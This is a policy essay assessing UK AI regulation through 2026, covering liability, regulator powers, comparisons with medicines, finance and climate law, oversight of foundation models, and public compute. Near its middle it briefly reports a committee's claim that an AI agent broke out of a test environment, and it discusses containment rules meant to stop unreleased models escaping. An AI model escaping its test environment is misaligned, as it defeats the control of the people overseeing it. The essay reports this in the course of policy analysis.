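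Ministers had two months to answer the Joint Committee. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness had argued to the inquiry that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical technology. That is correct, but it does not address how firms share liability under existing law. An earlier government was more worried. In 2024 it reported "early findings" that gaps in the law made it hard to hold developers to account and might expose business users to risks they did not fully understand, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*. It thought this was slowing the adoption of AI, a reason for reform that even a government focused on growth could accept.

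### Duties, powers and money for regulators

Davies thought regulation was needed as well as lawsuits. Three other recommendations in the 2023 report would strengthen regulators so that they could prevent some harms and collect evidence that individual claimants cannot get.

Recommendation 6 would give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the AI principles. Some regulators had told the government that they might lack a legal basis for considering the principles, and Davies warned that they might ignore any principle that conflicted with their existing duties. But Davies saw that a regulator could meet a duty to "have regard" with a sentence in its annual strategy, so the report adds that regulators should report to Parliament against set targets and publish data on their progress. The government would also have to respond if regulators found a serious risk that existing rules did not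 cover. These additions matter more than the duty itself because they would let Parliament see which regulators had not acted.

In Recommendation 7, Davies suggested that ministers explore a common set of powers for regulators, including powers over developers before release. To audit an AI system, a regulator may need access to its code, its data and the infrastructure it runs on, and not all regulators can demand this. Education regulators, for example, cannot compel organisations to publish particular data. Most regulators also look at a product only when someone sells or uses it, so they may never reach the company that built the underlying model. Birtwistle made the same point in 2025, saying that the medicines regulator could look along its supply chain but most others could not.

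Common powers could be wasteful, however. A foundation model may be used in products in dozens of sectors, so many regulators could ask its developer for the same test results, and few would have the staff to understand them. It would be cheaper for one expert body to inspect the developer and share its findings, while sector regulators handled particular uses. The Joint Committee's single regulator could do this, though it would depart further from the white paper than Davies proposed in 2023.

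Davies pointed out that regulators in civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail cost tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and argued that governing AI would be a task of similar scale. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the sum, as Davies did not estimate what AI regulators' work would cost. The government later set up a temporary fund of £10 million. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI, so an equal split would have given each less than £800,000. Regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation.

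### Lessons from medicines, finance and climate law

Davies returned to these questions a year later in *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), which looked at how Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. He and Smakman chose these fields because politicians and journalists already cited them as models for regulating AI, they differ greatly from one another, and all three matter to the economy.

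The institute commissioned outside experts to write a case study of each field, using published research, seven to ten interviews and a roundtable. The 28 interviews included regulators, companies, academics and campaigners. Smakman and Davies compared the results and drew six lessons:

1. Regulators need independence, legal backing and enough money to work over the long term.
2. Regulators and other independent bodies, not companies, should lead in setting the tests that show whether a product is safe and works.
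3. Duties to promote growth or innovation can conflict with safety.
4. Several independent institutions should check one another, so that industry cannot easily capture them all.
5. Monitoring should continue after a product goes on sale.
6. People who suffer harm need a way to get redress, such as an ombudsman.

The report is most useful on monitoring, because it shows established systems failing. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets doctors and patients report side effects, but an estimated 90% of adverse reactions go unreported. In a European study of cancer medicines, companies failed to complete 47% of the required follow-up work on time. An AI reporting scheme would probably do worse at first, because a job applicant may not know that software read their CV, whereas a patient knows they took a pill.

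The evidence on growth duties is weaker than the lesson suggests. In 2021 Parliament gave the medicines regulator an aim of creating a favourable environment for industry, and in 2023 it gave the main financial regulators a secondary aim of international competitiveness. Some interviewees thought the medicines regulator had since put industry's needs ahead of patients' safety. Smakman and Davies also cite research finding that two-thirds of drugs approved through faster routes work no better than existing treatments, and that these drugs have more safety problems and withdrawals.

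But faster approval is different from a growth duty. Regulators also use it to get promising drugs to very sick patients, and the figure does not show what the 2021 change did. The financial duty was about a year old when the report came out, too recent for a fair test. Financial history is better evidence. Competition to make London the largest financial centre encouraged deregulation from the 1960s to the 1980s, which brought growth but left the sector less stable. The danger is real, and Birtwistle told MPs and peers in 2025 that some regulators now had a legal duty to pay attention to growth. It is still unknown how much harm such duties do.

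Smakman and Davies also asked how each field divides liability along its supply chain, which Recommendation 8 had left open. They don't answer this in any of their six lessons, and they call responsibility for harm in the AI supply chain "an unsolved issue". Their findings on medicines are a reason to doubt that strict liability would solve it. Patients can already sue under the Consumer Protection Act, but interviewees rated their chances very low, because every drug harms some people and it is hard to prove that a particular drug was defective. A claimant would have much the same trouble proving that an AI model was defective if it was widely known to make mistakes.

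Smakman and Davies suggest two alternatives. The first is a no-fault scheme, which compensates people who show that a product harmed them, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Britain set up such schemes after the thalidomide and infected blood scandals, but only in response to political pressure. A scheme for AI would need a source of money and a definition of the harms it covered. The second is the system of personal accountability used in finance, under which regulators can fine senior managers or remove their approval to do the job. This works because managers need that approval. Nobody needs a licence to run an AI company, so ministers would have to create one or rely on fines.

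The comparison with medicines works best for AI products with a single purpose. Regulators can ask whether a drug treats a particular disease, and could ask whether a hiring tool picks good candidates without discriminating. They cannot run a trial of a foundation model for every possible use, and its developer may change it the following month. Strict testing can also favour large companies. Small drug developers often sell their discoveries, or the whole business, to bigger firms that can afford the trials, and costly duties on AI developers might have the same effect.

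Financial regulation is a closer comparison for AI risks that spread between firms. The Bank of England tests whether banks could survive several shocks at once, and a regulator might similarly ask what would happen if a model used by many hospitals or lenders failed. But regulators can measure banks' capital and liquidity, and there is no equally settled measure of resilience for AI.

Climate law offers the best answer to ministers who say it is too early to legislate. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a long-term target and created an independent committee to report on progress, so Parliament could later tighten the target without replacing the whole system. It also lets citizens sue the government over inadequate plans. In medicines and finance, the strongest rules mostly came after disasters, so their histories show the harm done by waiting but not whether early rules would have been good.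 Even the Climate Change Act built on existing emissions data and earlier voluntary targets. Emissions can be added up in tonnes, but a wrongful rejection by a hiring tool and a dangerous medical answer have no common unit. An AI law could copy the independent committee and the reports to Parliament, but it would need several measures of harm instead of a single target.

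## Oversight of foundation models and public investment in AI

In 2023 the government had no data on foundation models comparable to its data on emissions, and it relied largely on the industry to understand what developers were building. Davies warned that this could lead ministers to tailor regulation too closely to the needs of established companies.

### Why sector regulators struggle

The Ada Lovelace Institute report gives four reasons why foundation models are hard to regulate sector by sector. One is that they sit upstream of the products that regulators watch. By mid-2023 companies had built OpenAI's models into a search engine, a language course and a video game, so one fault in a model could appear in all three. A regulator examining only the language course might not know whether its maker or OpenAI should correct the fault.

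The models also serve many purposes and can gain new abilities as developers train them with more data and computing power. Sector rules are usually written for products with a known use, such as heart monitors.

Few companies can afford to build foundation models, and those companies employ much of the expertise. The share of people with AI doctorates who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Davies doubted that a single small regulator could challenge companies the size of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Some developers keep a model on their own servers, where they can correct or withdraw it, while others let anyone download it and cannot recall the copies.

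The models' position and versatility are good arguments against relying on sector regulators alone, but market power and open release would be just as hard for a central AI regulator to deal with. Having few developers may even make oversight easier, because a government has fewer companies to inspect. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to ask in November 2026 how fast AI was advancing, he planned just three conversations, with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

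### Legislation and reporting

Davies asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time immediately, since new powers over developers, clearer liability and compulsory reporting would probably all need an Act. In the meantime, the government could use its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, announced that April and led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. The taskforce could turn such promises into contracts, and Parliament could later make access compulsory.

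Davies proposes that the leading laboratories tell the government when they begin a large training run, which would give officials some warning of a more capable model. Under his proposals, developers would also have to provide access to training data, internal audit results and details of their supply chains. Training data could help the Information Commissioner find out whether a developer had used personal data unlawfully. An audit might reveal that a model was biased against CVs with career breaks, and supply chain data would show which hiring tools relied on it.

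Davies wanted these duties to cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK, not only the most advanced, or "frontier", ones. The frontier is hard to define or measure, and it changes over time. Regulators dealing with the whole range of harms would also need information about less advanced models that are widely used. Later evidence supports Davies's position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, to spread quickly, and a rule for frontier models would miss any that were slightly less advanced than the best.

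But "powerful" is no easier to define than "frontier", and the report sets no threshold. Parliament could base one on the amount of computing used in training, which officials can estimate, though it would have to keep revising the threshold. A foreign developer that gives its model away would also have little reason to report to the UK government.

Reporting would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release. The business committee also wants that power to exist, and lists its absence among the ten gaps in Britain's framework.

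### What counts as AI safety

The taskforce's job was to research "AI safety", a term with no settled meaning. Davies wanted it to mean keeping people and society safe from the whole range of harms that AI causes, which the report divides into four kinds:

- **accidental harms**, when a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, as in a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications
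- **misuse**, such as using a chatbot to produce misinformation
- **structural harms**, when AI changes the economy or politics, for example by altering jobs or weakening democratic institutions
- **upstream harms**, which companies cause while building AI, such as poor working conditions, environmental damage and improper use of personal data.

This covers almost everything that people dislike about AI, so an institution with such a remit would have to set priorities. Some commentators feared that AI could threaten human society as a whole, while others dismissed this as speculation that distracted from present harms. Davies thought these concerns conflicted less than they seemed to. The report argues that both problems call for the same institutional capabilities, particularly regulators who can examine upstream developers.

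Incident reporting, for example, serves both. Davies suggested a national record of AI failures, and cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. One office could receive reports of a hiring tool rejecting women and of an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, and might find that both systems used the same model. The business committee says such a breakout has already happened.

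A developer may use a powerful model internally before selling it, and strict rules on containing unreleased models could prevent the model from escaping or a thief from copying it. Such rules do not help a job applicant who was rejected after a released model read her CV. An ombudsman could help her seek compensation, but compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe.

Davies's claim is therefore right about gathering information but much weaker about acting on it. Work on security and work on discrimination also compete for money and need different staff, as a security engineer can't usually judge a discrimination case. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain could by then examine foundation models themselves, but ministers chose to do so for only some of the harms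 on Davies's list.

### UK policy in late 2026

By early December 2026 Parliament had still not passed the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 for developers of the most powerful models. As Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to go much further and support a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

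The AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, does most of the existing oversight. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who test advanced models and their safeguards. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Narayan's statement shows how fragile the institute's access is, since ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the laboratories and the US government to keep it.

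Shearer and Davies admire how quickly the institute acquired expertise. They also warn that it could end up giving the largest developers free services and publicity by testing their models. A power to publish its findings and insist on changes would largely address this concern, but the institute is not a regulator.

Narayan's first reasons for not bringing a bill were poor. At Labour's conference in September, Narayan said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said the minister was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the owner normally has to sue. The lack of infrastructure may not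 last, as Narayan wants to build much more of it. Both reasons also concern models trained in Britain, whereas Davies's reporting duties would cover foreign models sold there.

Narayan made a better argument in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833 that could enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Davies had likewise argued that rules achieve little without capable regulators. But Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and gave them a right to enter the mills, and the AI Security Institute has no such right.

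Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

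Smith (2026) reads the amendment far more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing it. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope if, for example, an energy company used its model. The bill had still not become law at the end of November. Even on Smith's reading, the bill is a cyber security measure and would do little about a biased hiring tool.

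### The case for waiting

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's most serious objection, which was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to regulate frontier AI, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Reynolds therefore opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

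If American companies withheld their newest models, British officials would have weaker tools for defending government systems, while attackers would not necessarily face the same limit. Narayan said in an October statement that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software across 18 departments. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If it lost access, the institute might also learn less from documents that the law obliged companies to provide than it now learns from testing their models.

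It is harder to say how likely this is. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has delays even without an AI law, and the EU's AI Act might help to explain only the gap of four percentage points. But these figures do not show how important each model was, and one missing model could matter greatly if it were the best at finding security flaws.

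Reynolds's objection applies most strongly to compulsory testing, because a company would have to wait for the results before it could sell its model. Davies asked mainly for notice and information. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, so a similar British duty would add little work. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has that power in law, but its practical effect depends on whether companies think the British market is worth the trouble.

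Burnham hopes to avoid the problem by securing an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Two of its four proposed guardrails would require developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how developers managed risks. Companies would have less reason to single Britain out if many countries had the same requirements. But agreement could take years, and Davies warned in 2023 that international commitments would be effective only if strong domestic rules supported them. A British reporting duty would be a modest start and could be written to match whatever the G20 agreed.

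### Public computing and a British rival to GPT-4

Britain is vulnerable to a loss of access partly because it has no leading developer of general-purpose AI. In 2023, Davies considered whether the state should fund one. Recommendation 18 argues that a concentrated market steers AI towards narrow commercial products such as chatbots, and that public investment could direct it towards uses with wider benefits, but that a publicly funded rival to GPT-4 would probably not bring enough benefit to justify the cost. Davies preferred projects that companies neglect, such as recommendation algorithms for public services and data analysis tools for local councils.

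Public compute became Davies's main answer to the same problem. The government's terms for using the computers matter as much as the number of chips. If a start-up develops a model on public machines and then sells itself to Google, taxpayers have in effect paid for some of Google's research. Davies and Vipra's *Computing Commons: Designing public compute for people and society*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, treats designing such schemes as both a social and a technical question.

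*Code Dependency* makes the political argument. It treats a fall in technology shares in January 2025 as recent, but Shearer and Davies must have finished it after the AI Security Institute was renamed in February 2025, because it uses the new name.

They want public support to come with conditions. A company that used public computing power might have to give the state an ownership stake, open its data to others or publish its model. Small organisations, independent researchers, public bodies and charities would get preference. An ownership stake is the easiest condition to defend, because taxpayers would gain if the company succeeded or a larger firm bought it. Publishing the model is riskier. The 2023 report itself says that open-source models are harder to control, and the business committee wants stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. This condition would suit a tool for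 planning bus routes better than a model that can find security flaws.

### The Action Plan and American investment

The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, after a review by Matt Clifford, the adviser who had helped found the AI Safety Institute. Shearer and Davies summarise the plan as promising to build up computing, data and skills, spread AI through business and public services, and support "homegrown" companies. It also proposed a National Data Library and a body called UK Sovereign AI to coordinate and fund British development.

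Shearer and Davies welcome the idea that the state should shape the technology, but they object that the plan would change where companies develop AI without changing what kind of AI they develop or who controls it. A British champion might behave like OpenAI or Meta, or a foreign company might buy it, as Google bought DeepMind. They also cite Babylon Health, a telemedicine company that told the NHS its chatbot would save money by reducing the need for GPs. The savings did not appear and the company collapsed. The case shows that officials should test such promises before paying for them, but it is only one failure, and public bodies have bought plenty of bad software from companies of every kind.

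The government responds mainly by pointing to economic growth. OECD estimates cited by the business committee suggest that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade. The committee says the top of that range would mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year. By the same arithmetic, the bottom would mean about £12 billion.

Shearer and Davies compare the hope that these gains will reach the public with New Labour's hope that a booming finance sector would benefit everyone. The comparison works for the plan's efforts to attract AI laboratories, which employ few people and cluster in a few places. It works less well for the adoption of AI, because a care home that saves time on paperwork may benefit wherever the software comes from. Its staff could still lose out if managers use the software to control their work more closely.

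In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. Davies wrote about the deal in the *Guardian* that year. Ministers welcomed the money as a source of growth and jobs. But the total is what the companies intend to spend, and much of the cost of a data centre goes on imported chips. The conditions in *Code Dependency* suggest also asking whether Britain obtained computing time for its researchers, a share of the profits or any say over how the companies use the data centres. Without these, the investment would bring more computers to Britain but leave it dependent on the same companies.

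Shearer and Davies thought Britain could accept being behind the frontier and act as a "fast follower", waiting to see which advances proved valuable and then finding cheaper ways to reproduce them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have done. This is sensible for most public services, since a council's planning department can manage with last year's model. It is a weaker strategy for cyber security, where a delay of a few months gives attackers time to exploit flaws that newer models can find. In 2025 they quoted a Goldman Sachs analyst's 2024 view that nobody had found a transformative use for generative AI. Work like the government's software repairs has since made that view look dated.

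The risk of losing access, which Recommendation 18 did not address, is another reason for public investment. Narayan told the conference in September that Britain needed enough data centres for "a minimal level of sovereign capability". A British model would be useful if it could keep essential work going when the American ones became unavailable, even if it performed less well. Downloading a good open-weight model and running it on public computers would provide some of that protection for much less than training a new one.
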